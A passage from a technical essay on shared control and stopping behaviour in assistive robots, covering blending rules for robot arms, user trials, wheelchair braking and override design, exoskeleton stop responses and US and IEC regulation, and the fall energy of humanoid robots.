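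Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, do without a list of goals. Their robot runs a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot's share depends on whether the model and the user want to move in the same direction:

α = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−6c)),

where c is the cosine of the angle between the two commands. If they point the same way, c is 1 and α is 0.998. At right angles, c is 0 and α is 0.5. If they are directly opposed, c is −1 and α is about 0.002, so in the cup example the arm would move at +0.199 metres per second, almost exactly as the user asked. The robot does nearly all the steering while the two agree, and gives way when they don't.

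In this design, α is 1 when the user gives no command, so the robot carries on alone. Letting go of the joystick stops an ordinary arm, but here it gives the robot full control. A user who lets go in alarm would need a separate way to stop the arm.

The researchers behind *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* made the opposite choice for driving between rooms. Their robot advances along its planned route only while the user signals "forward", and a "backward" signal cancels the plan's influence at once. If the user turns one way and the planner the other, the user's turn wins. For lining up the arm with an object, they add the robot's command to the user's without shrinking the user's part:

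u = u_user + α × u_robot

In the cup example, the arm would still move towards the user's cup at 0.10 metres per second even at α = 1. The robot could reverse the arm only by commanding a higher speed than the user did.

### Effort, time and satisfaction

A robot's help can save the user effort without saving time, and even when it saves both, the user may not be happier. Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, found something close to this in a three-week trial with ten people with spinal cord injuries. The participants used a robot arm that stood beside their wheelchair to fetch six household objects from two shelves. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to manual or autonomous control. The manual group controlled the position and angle of the robot's hand. The autonomous group clicked on the object in a camera image, and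 the arm reached for it and grasped it by itself.

The autonomous group put in much less effort, needing far fewer clicks. The difference in time mostly disappeared by the end because the manual group got faster with practice. According to the laboratory's page, the autonomous group was significantly faster over the three weeks only with objects on the low shelf, 15 centimetres above the floor, where the gripper tended to block the user's view.

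Users' satisfaction did not track the effort they had to make. *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, an earlier report on the trial by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, gives scores from a questionnaire on how the device affected users' competence, adaptability and self-esteem. On a scale from −3 to +3, the autonomous group averaged 2.00 and the manual group 2.19. In interviews, users said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but were satisfied with being in charge in manual mode.

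Later papers describe this result inconsistently. One reports significantly higher satisfaction with manual control, while Kronhardt and colleagues report no significant difference. The 2010 report gives no significance test for the two averages, and a gap of 0.19 between two small groups, neither of which tried the other mode, is weak evidence of a difference. The autonomous group even scored slightly higher on self-esteem. The trial does support the conclusion that a large saving in effort produced no visible gain in satisfaction.

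In the report's autonomous group, people who needed more clicks tended to be less satisfied, with a correlation of −0.90. In the manual group, the correlation was only −0.30 and not significant. Users may forgive their own mistakes more readily than the machine's, but ten people are too few to be sure.

In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024) ran a larger trial and asked 24 wheelchair users with limited use of their arms how much automation they wanted. At a trade fair for rehabilitation and care, the participants used a Jaco arm to move boxes from a shelf to a basket. The software suggested combined movements, such as moving forward while turning the wrist, and displayed each one as an arrow in smart glasses. The user drove the arm along the arrow or switched to another suggestion.

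All participants completed the task. In questionnaires, they reported low physical demands and little time pressure, but learning the system was tiring, and some felt mentally overstrained. People who already used a robotic arm with an ordinary joystick found it hard to adjust. Task times did not differ significantly between the input devices, and the trial had no manual mode for comparison. Most participants liked the system, though they were often unsure what the arm would do if they followed an arrow. They wanted to see which object the software was targeting, and some wanted the option of steering by hand as well.

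On a scale from 0 (manual) to 10 (fully autonomous), the most common preference was 5. The other answers were spread fairly evenly over the lower levels, and nobody chose the highest ones. Nanavati and colleagues recount similar views from interviews at the start of the project, when participants were wary of failures in fully autonomous robots and wanted to be in control at all times. The peak at 5 is less informative than it looks, because people tend to choose the middle of such scales and these participants had just spent an hour with a system near the middle of this one. The lack of votes for full autonomy is better evidence, because nothing in the set-up discouraged that answer.

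In the 2026 trial by Zhou and colleagues, shared control did well on all three counts. Thirteen able-bodied people used a real robot arm, which they watched through a webcam, to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They steered it alone and with three versions of shared control, without knowing which version was running.

| Who steers | Success | Time when successful | Workload (0–100) | First choice of |
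|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8% | 45 s | – | – |
| User alone | 35% | 42 s | 54 | 0 people |
| Half each while the user pushes | 64% | 34 s | 39 | 4 people |
| Share depends on agreement | 67% | 36 s | 41 | 3 people |
| User alone while pushing, otherwise robot | 77% | 38 s | 36 | 6 people |

In the most successful version, the user takes over completely by touching the controls and hands control back by letting go, so the user's and robot's commands are never blended. In a simulated test with 14 people, the equal blend did no better than steering alone, with 44 per cent success for both, and it didn't reduce the workload. Zhou and colleagues think this is because one task required people to push steadily against the robot's plan, and at α = 0.5 an equal and opposite push from the robot cancels theirs out.

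The participants were aged 18 to 37 and could use a gamepad with both hands. The robot was also unusually unreliable, succeeding 8 per cent of the time by itself, so people had good reason to take over. But Zhou's team also tested the system at home with one experienced user with quadriplegia, who succeeded at least as often with shared control, and in less time.

In the twelve-day home trial of muscle-signal control, one user's time for fetching a drink fell by about 33 seconds a day when he steered by himself and by about 55 seconds a day when the robot helped to line up the arm. His times also varied 2.3 times as much without the help. The comparison somewhat favours the robot's help, because the researchers introduced it on day nine, when he already had a week's practice. For tasks close by and in plain view, he was sometimes just as fast alone. Once, the software mistook a two-coloured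 cup for its lid, which contributed to a delay of a minute and a quarter.

These trials favour arms that by default follow the user's command when it conflicts with the robot's, and that let the user change how much help the robot gives. This default is less reliable for users whose movements don't always express what they want, because a spasm against the joystick would also count as taking over. The arm therefore still needs speed and force limits, whoever is steering.

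### When a wheelchair brakes for its driver

A two-axis joystick can control all of a powered wheelchair's movements, since the chair only moves forwards and backwards and turns. The reason for sharing control is safety. Some users can't turn their head to see behind them, some react slowly, and some forget that the chair is wider than they are. Care homes may refuse a powered wheelchair to a resident with dementia because of the danger to other residents, leaving that resident dependent on somebody to push.

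The gentlest veto is a gradual one. The household robot in the twelve-day trial slows down near obstacles by multiplying the driver's speed by a factor:

factor = (distance from sensor to obstacle − distance from sensor to front edge) ÷ length of the slowing zone,

limited to values between 0 and 1. Take a wheelchair whose sensor sits 0.2 metres behind the tip of the footrest, with a slowing zone of 1 metre. If the driver asks for 1.5 metres per second and the sensor registers a wall 0.7 metres away, the factor is 0.5 and the chair moves at 0.75 metres per second. It comes to rest as the footrest reaches the wall.

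A factor like this can only reduce speed, so unlike the blending rule, it can never move the chair against the driver's command. But it can leave the driver stuck, because sensors detect a table as an obstacle even when the driver needs to get their knees under it to eat. Doorways, lifts and van ramps cause similar trouble.

Steering away from an obstacle avoids some of these standstills, but it moves the chair in a way the driver didn't ask for. A chair that swerves around a pedestrian on a pavement may head for the kerb. A chair should therefore steer itself only onto ground that its sensors cover, and brake otherwise.

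Whether a veto makes sense depends on the harm on both sides. If p is the probability that the danger is real, stopping is the better choice when p × harm of a collision is greater than (1 − p) × harm of a false stop. The chair should therefore stop when

p > harm of a false stop ÷ (harm of a false stop + harm of a collision).

With invented values for the harm, the threshold varies enormously:

| Situation | Harm of a false stop | Harm of carrying on into the danger | Stop if p exceeds |
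|---|---|---|---|
| A door frame at home | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| The top of a staircase | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| A possible obstacle in the middle of a road, probably a plastic bag | 50 | 4 | 93% |

A chair with a single threshold for every place will be either too timid on the road or too bold at the stairs.

### Trials with older drivers and a product on sale

Viswanathan and colleagues, in *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment* (2017), let residents of long-term care try three kinds of help. The chair limited its speed near obstacles, corrected the steering, or drove itself. A researcher with a remote control stood in for the software, so residents could try the system before it was built. Preferences differed from person to person, which is a reason not to prescribe one mode for everyone diagnosed with dementia. Because a person controlled the help,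 the study can't show how residents would feel about errors made by real sensors.

How, Wang and Mihailidis tested a working system in *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (2013). It used a camera to stop the chair before a collision and a recorded voice to suggest which way to turn. Only two participants completed the trials. They had fewer collisions with the system. They also found driving less demanding but didn't finish the obstacle course any faster, which is similar to the result for Kim's robotic arm.

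People with other disabilities may want less intervention. Nejati Javaremi and Argall cite a study in which wheelchair users with spinal cord injuries preferred to keep as much control as possible. These users know their own abilities better than a sensor can measure them, and many have driven the same chair for years.

LUCI, an American add-on for ordinary powered wheelchairs launched in 2020, uses cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors to automatically slow or stop the chair near obstacles and drop-offs. Viswanathan founded Braze Mobility, which sells a simpler add-on that warns the driver with lights, sounds or vibration but doesn't brake. A warning can't strand the driver in the road by stopping the chair, but it's of little use to someone who doesn't understand it or can't respond in time.

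### A false stop in the middle of the road

Suppose a man in a wheelchair is crossing a road 7 metres wide at 1.5 metres per second. Halfway across, low sun blinds a camera on the chair, and the chair stops for an obstacle that isn't there.

Without the stop, he would have reached the pavement in 2.3 seconds. After the stop, he needs about a second to realise what has happened and three more to find and work the override. If the chair lets him continue at half speed, the remaining 3.5 metres take 4.7 seconds. He spends 8.7 seconds in the second half of the road, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres per hour to cover about 120 metres.

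A surprised driver at that speed needs about 35 metres to react and stop on a dry road, so an attentive driver who can see the wheelchair will probably stop in time. But the man's safety then depends on the driver paying attention, and he had waited for a gap in the traffic to avoid that.

Even rare false stops can matter. If he crosses four roads of this width a day, he drives about 10 kilometres a year on roads. A chair that stops falsely once every 20 kilometres would strand him on a road once every two years. Among 10,000 such users, that makes about 14 false stops on roads a day. This estimate assumes that false stops are as common on roads as elsewhere, but glare, rain and puddles probably make them more common there.

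After this kind of veto, the chair should release the brake as soon as the sensor's reading clears, provided the driver is still asking to move. It should not stay stopped until somebody resets it, as it might after an emergency stop, or until the driver switches the power off and on again. If the evidence is weak, slowing down with a loud warning may be better than stopping.

### A stop on a slope

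A powered wheelchair normally has brakes that engage when the power is off, so it stays put on a ramp after a stop, but the stop itself can be dangerous.

On a ramp that rises 1 metre in 12, gravity accelerates a wheelchair and its driver downhill at about 0.8 metres per second squared. If the chair brakes at 2 metres per second squared on the way down, the seat, straps and driver's muscles have to hold the driver back against the sum of the two, 2.8 metres per second squared. For a 70-kilogram person, this takes about 197 newtons, compared with 140 on level ground. Someone with weak trunk muscles and no chest strap may fold forwards, possibly onto the joystick, pushing it forwards and driving the chair on.

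Braking at 1 metre per second squared reduces the force to about 127 newtons. But from 1.5 metres per second, the chair travels 1.1 metres before it stops, twice as far as with the harder braking. The sensors therefore have to detect the obstacle earlier, or the chair has to go down ramps more slowly. Slowing down at the top of the ramp is better because it needs no sudden decision.

After a false stop on a ramp, a carer may also be tempted to release the brakes by hand and push. If the chair and its driver together weigh 200 kilograms, the carer suddenly has to hold back a force of about 160 newtons, roughly the weight of 16 kilograms, on a surface that may be wet. Driving the chair off the ramp using its motors is safer, so the override has to work on ramps too.

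### What ISO 7176-14 covers

Powered wheelchairs generally have no red emergency stop button. The driver stops by releasing the joystick, and the emergency-stop clause in the European Machinery Regulation doesn't cover driving mobile machines.

The international standard for the electronics is ISO 7176-14, *Power and control systems for electrically powered wheelchairs and scooters*, whose current edition dates from 2022. It sets requirements and tests for safety and performance in normal use and under some conditions of abuse and failure. It also limits the force needed to operate certain controls, which matters to users with weak hands. It applies to one-person wheelchairs and scooters with a top speed of no more than 15 kilometres per hour.

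The standard addresses what the chair does when its controls or electronics fail. In the crossing example, the camera and brakes work but the software reaches a wrong conclusion, which isn't a failure of that kind. The scope of ISO 7176-14 doesn't mention obstacle detection, an acceptable rate of false stops, or a driver's right to override one, so a maker could meet the standard and still sell a chair that strands people. An add-on also changes the signals between a joystick and motors that someone else tested together. Its maker ought to show that the combination still meets the standard, including when the add-on loses power.

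### Who may override the veto

The driver of a wheelchair should be able to override its automatic braking by default. He may know, for example, that the obstacle is only a plastic bag. He also bears most of the risk, and in the middle of a road he may be the only person close enough to act. Asking him to confirm every braking manoeuvre beforehand would take too much time, as it does when a feeding robot asks before every bite, but a way to cancel the braking afterwards requires nothing from him until he needs it.

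The override has to work through whatever the driver already uses to steer. Someone who drives with their chin can't use a small button on the back of the chair. The driver could instead release the joystick and then push it forward twice, which takes about a second and can't be done by accident by a person who has slumped onto the joystick. The chair could then ignore the obstacle for ten seconds while moving at walking pace, which is fast enough to clear the road. Indoors, it could move at a crawl to get close to a table.

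Drop-offs justify a stricter rule, because a chair that rolls slowly over the top step falls as far as one moving fast. It is reasonable to require a separate switch or a carer's agreement before the chair continues. The driver still needs a way to override a false alarm, such as when the sensor mistakes a van's ramp for a ledge and stops the chair from boarding.

For drivers with cognitive impairment, the family and the therapist who fits the chair may want to let only a carer override some of the chair's stops. They should decide this with the driver for each hazard, since a woman who no longer recognises a staircase may still judge her approach to a dinner table well. If she can't override a stop herself, she shouldn't cross roads in that chair without a companion who can. This restricts her, but less than having no powered chair would.

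The carer's control should both release the brakes for driving and stop the chair. The case for giving a remote operator either power is weaker, because the sunlight that caused the false stop may also blind the chair's camera. The maker should not be able to override the chair in real time, but it needs records of where drivers cancel the braking. If most drivers cancel it at the same kind of doorway, the braking threshold is wrong and the maker should change it.

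## Powered exoskeletons, which hold their wearer up

A powered leg exoskeleton is a motorised brace strapped to the legs and trunk. If the wearer's legs are paralysed, they stay upright only while the device keeps their knees from folding, whereas a wheelchair user is still seated if the chair stops by mistake. The first models that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale have motors at the hips and knees and a rechargeable battery, according to *Powered Exoskeletons*, a set of slides by Saha, an FDA reviewer. These models can't balance by themselves, so the wearer also leans on crutches or a walking frame.

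### Who starts each step

During a step, the exoskeleton keeps one leg stiff, bends the hip and knee of the other, swings that foot forward and straightens the knee before the foot lands. Software controls the joints throughout, following a pattern that a therapist has adjusted to the wearer, so the wearer mostly controls just the timing.

Wearers of the ReWalk, the first such device on the US market, use a wrist remote to choose between sitting, standing and walking, then tip the trunk forward to start a step. The Indego also responds to leaning. Therapists can choose from three settings on Ekso Bionics' clinic device. The therapist presses a button for every step, the wearer presses a button on the crutches or walker, or the software starts the step once the wearer has moved their hips forward and to one side. Wearers need some remaining hip or knee function to trigger Cyberdyne's device,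 according to Innolitics' *K171909 · Cyberdyne, Inc*, a summary of the company's FDA filing.

| What starts the movement | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning the trunk forward | ReWalk, Indego | The wearer bends to look at the floor, and the leg swings |
| Shifting the hips | Ekso | A tired wearer can't shift far enough, and nothing happens |
| A button on the crutch or walker | Ekso | The wearer presses with weight still on the leg that should lift |
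| A button in the therapist's hand | Ekso | The step comes before the wearer is ready |
| Remaining muscle function | Cyberdyne | A spasm resembles an attempt to move |
| A joystick | Wandercraft's Eve | The wearer can't halt in mid-step just by letting go |

According to a filing reproduced by Innolitics, a therapist can configure, operate and monitor the Indego through a wireless app, and works with the patient to stand up, walk, stop and sit down. This is useful in training, but it means that both the therapist and the patient can give the device commands.

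An exoskeleton that needs a new lean or button press for every step gives its wearer more control over each step than most users of feeding robots have over each movement of the arm. But each signal can be wrong. If one step in 500 starts at the wrong moment, someone who takes 1,000 steps in a session has to recover from about two mistimed steps.

The software should therefore also block a step when the foot to be lifted still carries much of the wearer's weight, because the other leg isn't ready to take over. Blocking a step has its own danger, since the wearer has already leaned forward expecting it and now hangs over the crutches. A vibration or tone at that moment would at least signal them to lean back.

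### Four ways to stop in mid-step

Suppose a paralysed woman is walking in a powered exoskeleton, using crutches, at 0.3 metres per second. Somebody presses a stop button or the battery fails while her left foot is in the air and her right leg is supporting her.

If the joints go slack, as they would after a category 0 stop in a device without brakes, her right knee buckles. Her hips are about 0.9 metres above the floor. In free fall they would land after

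time = √(2 × 0.9 ÷ 9.81) ≈ 0.43 seconds

at about 4.2 metres per second. The crutches and the folding legs slow a real fall somewhat, but a companion who needs a second to react still can't catch her unless they are already holding on. She may break a hip or wrist, hit her head, or land on a leg twisted beneath her. Slack joints make sense only for wearers who can stand on their own legs, for whom a stiff brace may be the greater hindrance.

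Locked joints keep the knee from buckling but don't stop the body's forward movement. She now tips like a plank over the front edge of whatever supports her. To come to rest without tipping over, her centre of gravity must be at least this far behind that edge:

distance = speed × √(height of the centre of gravity ÷ g)

With a height of 1 metre and gravitational acceleration, g, of 9.81 metres per second squared, the distance is about 10 centimetres at 0.3 metres per second and 19 centimetres at 0.6 metres per second. Crutches planted 40 centimetres ahead give her enough room if her arms hold. Without crutches, she depends on the front of one foot, and late in the step her weight is already close to the toes or past them. Locking is therefore a reasonable response if the exoskeleton is used with crutches, but a poor one otherwise.

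Farris, Quintero and Goldfarb (2011), in *Preliminary Evaluation of a Powered Lower Limb Orthosis to Aid Walking in Paraplegic Individuals*, describe a Vanderbilt University prototype that was later developed into the Indego. The prototype's knee brakes lock when the power fails, so the knees don't buckle.

A device can also let its wearer down slowly. *FDA-cleared exoskeleton puts spinal-cord patients back on their feet* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports that Wandercraft's Eve has a brake that lowers the wearer gradually if the power fails. If the descent takes five seconds, the hips sink at 18 centimetres per second on average, and a companion has time to take hold or push a chair underneath. But a brake in the joints only slows the folding of the legs and can't keep the body above the feet, so somebody may have to guide the descent. The wearer can also trap a foot, strike furniture, or end up on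 the floor, unable to get up alone.

The remaining response is to finish the step and then stand. Exoskeletons that need a separate lean for each step make ordinary stops this way. When the wearer stops leaning, the foot lands and no further step follows. This leaves her on two feet, but it needs power and working sensors, and it takes most of a second. It is the wrong response if her foot has caught on a door sill, because the motors would push her leg against the sill.

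No single response suits every fault:

| What has happened | Best response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The battery fails, and the wearer has crutches | Lock the knees | The arms can steady the body until help comes |
| The battery fails, and the wearer has no crutches | Lower slowly | A locked body may topple |
| The swinging foot catches on a rug | Halt that leg and keep the other stiff | Finishing the step would load the trapped leg |
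| The wearer faints while standing | Lower slowly | Locked joints would hold a fainting person upright, with too little blood reaching the brain |
| A faulty motor forces a knee to bend | Cut power to that motor and brake the joint | More power means more force on the bone |
| The companion wants the wearer to stop | Finish the step and stand | Nothing is wrong with the machine |

An exoskeleton can tell some of these cases apart by itself. Falling battery voltage is easy to measure, and a blocked leg raises the motor current. Fainting is harder to detect, and a companion will usually notice it sooner.

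### US rules treat stopping as a hazard

In 2013, Argo Medical Technologies, the ReWalk's maker, asked the FDA to classify its device. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Physical Medicine Devices; Classification of the Powered Exoskeleton* (2015) put powered exoskeletons in class II, the middle risk class, and set special controls, conditions that every such device must meet. Patients can get one only by prescription.

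The order lists the risks the FDA expects, starting with falls. Premature battery failure has its own entry. Under malfunctions, the FDA gives "device stoppage, unintended movement" as examples of unanticipated operation. Both are in the same row of its table, with the same tests to reduce the risk, although in most machinery stopping is the remedy for unintended movement.

The resulting regulation, 21 CFR 890.3480, does not require an emergency stop. In FindLaw's copy, current as of January 2025, the maker must verify and validate manual override controls only "if present". The maker must also show in simulated use that commands and safeguards work under worst-case conditions and after durability testing. The maker must test battery performance and safety too, but the regulation doesn't specify what the joints must do when the power runs out. Locking the joints and lowering the wearer slowly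 can both be acceptable if the maker's evidence supports them.

The regulation requires that, after the maker's training programme, the clinician, user and companion can identify safe places to use the device, operate it there, and use all its safety features. A companion who knows how to steady the wearer but not how to release a locked knee would not meet this requirement. The regulation doesn't require a companion for every exoskeleton, but clinical testing must account for the level of supervision needed, and the labelling must state the supervision and surroundings in which the maker tested the device, along with the adverse events.

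This approach suits exoskeletons better than a compulsory red button, because the FDA can judge each maker's stop response on the evidence. But two exoskeletons in the same clinic may respond to a stop in opposite ways, and a therapist who uses both has only training and the manuals to prevent mistakes.

### An emergency stop that may leave the power on

The medical standard for these devices is IEC 80601-2-78, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers medical robots that physically interact with patients to support, restore or assess their movement. The amended edition, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2024), defines an emergency stop much as ISO 13850 does, as a manual last resort with no automatic restart.

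According to a note to the definition, an emergency stop "does not necessarily shut down all the power". This matters for a machine that holds somebody up, because the knees can stay stiff under power, or the device can go on balancing, and the control still counts as an emergency stop. The note refers makers to IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment, which requires that an emergency stop not introduce a further mechanical hazard. A button that drops a paralysed wearer on the floor would be unlikely to meet that requirement. The general standard also requires that losing and regaining power not compromise basic safety.

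*Safety Testing in Healthcare Robotics* (2019), an article by the testing company UL Solutions, lists the ways of walking the committee had in mind: with no support other than the robot, with crutches or a walker, with help from an operator who isn't the patient, or in a suspension system that catches a fall. The same stop response carries a different risk in each case. For example, even slack joints may do little harm to a wearer in a ceiling harness.

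UL Solutions also explains the standard's emphasis on situation awareness, meaning that the operator perceives and understands what the robot is doing and can predict what it will do next. Without that, the companion can't react in time. A display on the wearer's wrist doesn't help a companion standing behind them, so a tone before each change between sitting, standing and walking would be more useful to both.

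ISO's project page, *Medical electrical equipment*, lists the second edition of 80601-2-78 as a draft open for comment. The scope in BSI's *BS EN 80601-2-78 Ed.2.0 Medical electrical equipment* names exoskeletons. It excludes feeding robots and refers their makers to ISO 13482, although that standard excludes medical devices.

### Falls, fractures and missing reports

Trials have recorded few falls, but many trials would have missed falls or prevented them. The 2021 review *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* covered 87 studies. Only 36 gave any information on adverse effects, and only one reported falls, by three patients.

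An earlier review, *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* (2015), appears to describe the same study in more detail. Two participants had three falls between them because of programming errors in the exoskeleton, and a third participant fell more than ten times because of faulty forearm crutches. An overhead tether caught them each time. All 15 studies in the review used a tether or had somebody guarding the participant closely, so their results show that people can catch a falling wearer in a clinic, but not how often an exoskeleton would let somebody fall at home.

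Wearers can also break bones without falling, because bones that haven't carried weight for years become thin. *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* (2024), a randomised trial, recorded 11 fractures and attributed two to the exoskeleton. Both occurred while participants were first standing and stepping, with no fall or other accident. X-rays suggested that the heel bones might already have been broken, so the researchers began to X-ray all participants' feet before they used the device. No further device-related fractures occurred.

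In the same trial, 12 of the 78 people in the exoskeleton group (15.4 per cent) had at least one serious adverse event after randomisation, compared with 14 of the 83 (16.9 per cent) who received standard care. The similar rates are reassuring about overall health, but the groups are too small to rule out a modest increase in a rare injury such as a fracture.

Screening doesn't always prevent fractures. In the feasibility study *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* (2018), one participant broke both heel bones after two familiarisation sessions and one training session. An experienced physiotherapist had screened this person and checked that they could tolerate standing for at least 30 minutes, as the manufacturer recommended. The study cites a review's estimate that 3.4 per cent of users suffer a fracture. However, researchers don't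 classify fractures consistently, and *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability* (2023) notes that some trials don't count them as serious.

A study by He and colleagues covered the FDA's database of adverse-event reports as well as published papers. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events During the Use of Stationary Gait Robots* reports that they found malfunctions, skin and tissue damage, and two cases of broken bones. Such a database helps identify what can go wrong, but it can't be used to calculate a rate, because many incidents go unreported and nobody records how many steps all users took.

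A comparison with unpowered leg braces is more informative, since those also hold a paralysed person up. In the 2025 trial *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability*, participants did 100 training sessions with the ABLE exoskeleton and 100 with braces. Researchers counted 17 adverse events with the exoskeleton and 31 with the braces, mostly skin damage and pain. The motors don't seem to have made walking more dangerous, at least under supervision. The 2023 ABLE study recorded eight device-related events, five of them mild. Two resulted from device defects, and neither caused lasting harm.

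We can learn very little about emergency stops from these figures. The common injuries come from straps, pressure and the load on weak bones, and a stop button would not have prevented them. There is almost no published experience of the dangerous moment, when the exoskeleton stops in mid-step with nobody holding on.

### Exoskeletons that balance without crutches

The French company Wandercraft builds exoskeletons that balance themselves, so wearers have their hands free and people whose arms are too weak for crutches can use them. Its clinic model, Atalante, has 12 powered joint movements, according to Innolitics' *K232077 · Wandercraft SAS*. The FDA cleared that version in December 2023 for rehabilitation after a stroke or a spinal cord injury between the middle of the back and the lower spine. In July 2026, Ecuador approved Atalante X for a wider group, including people with spinal cord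 injuries in the neck and people with multiple sclerosis, according to Wandercraft (2026).

Eve is Wandercraft's exoskeleton for the home. In a statement of 11 August, Wandercraft (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared it for adults with a spinal cord injury at any level, provided they can operate its remote. The clearance allows the company to sell Eve for use on level floors indoors and on adjoining level areas such as patios. A specially trained companion must supervise the user, even at home. The company planned to start US sales on 17 September.

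A self-balancing exoskeleton is a dynamically stable robot worn by a person. Like a free-standing humanoid, it must actively keep its balance, but if it falls, its wearer falls with it and can't step out of the way. Locking the joints during a step could topple it, so stopping safely at that point requires power and working software. If both fail, the best remaining option is to lower the wearer slowly, and the wearer's safety then depends partly on the companion.

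Evidence from home use is thin. Kardoudi reports on a trial of Eve in which 16 pairs had 17 incidents, including one fall without injury. If one wearer in 16 fell, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who would fall in such a trial is about 0.2 to 30 per cent. Atalante has a longer record in clinics. The review *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation* (2026) mentions two serious events in one study, dizziness and slurred speech, which the researchers judged unrelated to the device. But results from clinics, where staff are on hand, may not apply to homes, where the companion may be a spouse in their seventies.

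On 1 October 2026, Wandercraft (2026) announced that it had bought Ekso Bionics. Wandercraft now supports Atalante X, Eve, Ekso's clinic device and the Indego Personal, so one company is responsible for both exoskeletons used with crutches and exoskeletons used without them. It should give their stop controls the same shape and label only where the controls have the same effect.

### What the button should do, and who should hold it

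A conventional emergency stop that cuts all power and leaves the joints free increases the risk to a paralysed wearer at nearly every moment of walking. Its one clear benefit is that it stops a motor that is forcing a joint the wrong way, but a device can also do this by disconnecting only that motor and braking the joint.

As with a feeding arm, reaction time limits what any button can do. If a foot is in the air for 0.8 seconds and the stop takes effect after 1.2, the foot has already landed, so someone who presses the button because a step looks wrong will interrupt the next one. Pressing the button should therefore normally prevent further steps, with the device putting both feet down, staying stiff or balancing, and waiting. Such a button modestly lowers the risk, and the Machinery Regulation can accommodate it because putting a foot down can count as a safeguard movement. Faster dangers,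 such as a blocked leg or a failing motor, need a protective stop.

Both the wearer and the companion should have this control. The wearer feels a spasm or dizziness first, but someone on crutches can't reach for a button on the hip without giving up part of their support, so the wearer's switch should be under the thumb, on the crutch handle or joystick. The companion needs a separate switch they can use by feel, because their eyes and at least one hand should be on the wearer. A phone app is a poor choice because the screen may be locked, the wireless link may drop, and the companion would have to look away from the wearer.

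Lowering the wearer to the floor should require a second, deliberate command, since a person who is standing safely gains little from it. A conscious wearer should give that command or agree to it. If the wearer has fainted, the companion should be able to give it alone. The device should lower the wearer on its own only when it can no longer hold them up.

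## Humanoid robots that fall when the power is cut

When an exoskeleton falls, its wearer falls with it. A humanoid robot, which has a torso, two arms and usually two legs, stands by itself, so its fall endangers anyone beside it. In a home, that person is often the user, who may be unable to move out of the way.

### Why a standing robot falls over

A table stays up without power because its legs are rigid and its centre of gravity lies above the area between them. A two-legged robot has a much smaller area to stand on, and its legs bend at the hips, knees and ankles unless motors hold them. It stays upright by measuring its tilt many times a second and shifting its weight, or by taking a step when that isn't enough.

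If a power cut leaves a humanoid robot's joints slack, its knees buckle. If brakes lock the joints, whether the robot stays up depends on its pose. Suppose its feet are 25 centimetres long and its centre of gravity is 80 centimetres above their middle. With its joints locked, it tips over once it leans about 9 degrees forward. If it is standing on one foot that is 10 centimetres wide, a sideways lean of less than 4 degrees is enough to tip it over.

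Locking the joints helps a walking robot even less. By the tipping rule for exoskeletons, a robot that locks up while moving at 1 metre per second stays upright only if its centre of gravity is at least 29 centimetres behind the front edge of its foot. That distance is longer than the foot, so the robot falls over even if every brake works.

### How hard it lands

Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, give an average height of 163 centimetres and an average weight of 66 kilograms for current humanoids. The simplest model of such a robot is a uniform rod that tips over about its feet. Its centre of gravity drops by half its length L, so the energy at impact is

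energy = mass × g × L ÷ 2 = 66 × 9.81 × 0.815 ≈ 530 joules.

A 25-kilogram sack of cement has that much energy after falling a little over 2 metres. In the rod, all of it goes into rotation about the feet, and the far end moves fastest:

head speed = √(3 × g × L) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.63) ≈ 6.9 metres per second.

An object dropped from the same height would land at only 5.7 metres per second. Mass cancels out of the formula for speed, so a lighter robot of the same height hits just as fast but with less energy. The light and heavy models in the table are invented.

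| Robot | Weight | Height | Energy at the floor | Head speed at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average humanoid | 66 kg | 1.63 m | 530 J | 6.9 m/s |
| Light home model, same height | 30 kg | 1.63 m | 240 J | 6.9 m/s |
| Light home model, shorter | 30 kg | 1.30 m | 190 J | 6.2 m/s |
| Heavy model | 80 kg | 1.80 m | 710 J | 7.3 m/s |

A person near a falling humanoid has little time to get out of the way. A rod as long as the average humanoid is tall, starting at rest 5 degrees from vertical, reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds. Someone who needs a second to notice the fall has about 0.2 seconds left to move.

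A falling robot also hits harder the lower the user is. If the average robot's head strikes a person in a wheelchair at a height of 1.2 metres, the fall has released about 140 joules and the head is moving at 3.6 metres per second. For someone lying on a bed 60 centimetres high, the figures are about 330 joules and 5.5 metres per second. For a toddler on the floor, or an old man who has fallen and is waiting for the robot to help him up, the fall has released nearly all its energy by the time the robot hits them.

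The rod is a crude model because a real robot's weight isn't evenly spread and its feet may slip. If its joints go slack, it crumples instead of toppling stiffly, and friction in the gears absorbs some of the energy. For a robot that starts at rest, 530 joules is therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical fall. Walking at 1 metre per second would add about 33 joules. A robot carrying a pan of hot soup could also scald someone, a danger the formula doesn't cover. The energy alone doesn't determine the injury, which also depends on what hits the person, how soft it is, and whether the person's head is free to move or lies against the floor.

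Prather and Keller warn that a fallen robot weighing over 60 kilograms could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath it. Even a 30-kilogram robot could trap many users of assistive robots, because they couldn't push that weight off their chest.

### A stop that needs more movement

The standard safe state for an ordinary robot arm bolted to a table is with every joint braked and the power off. Prather and Keller write that one must generally assume a humanoid locked in a pose is unstable. Existing robot safety standards are based on the assumption, usually unstated, that the robot has a fixed or statically stable base.

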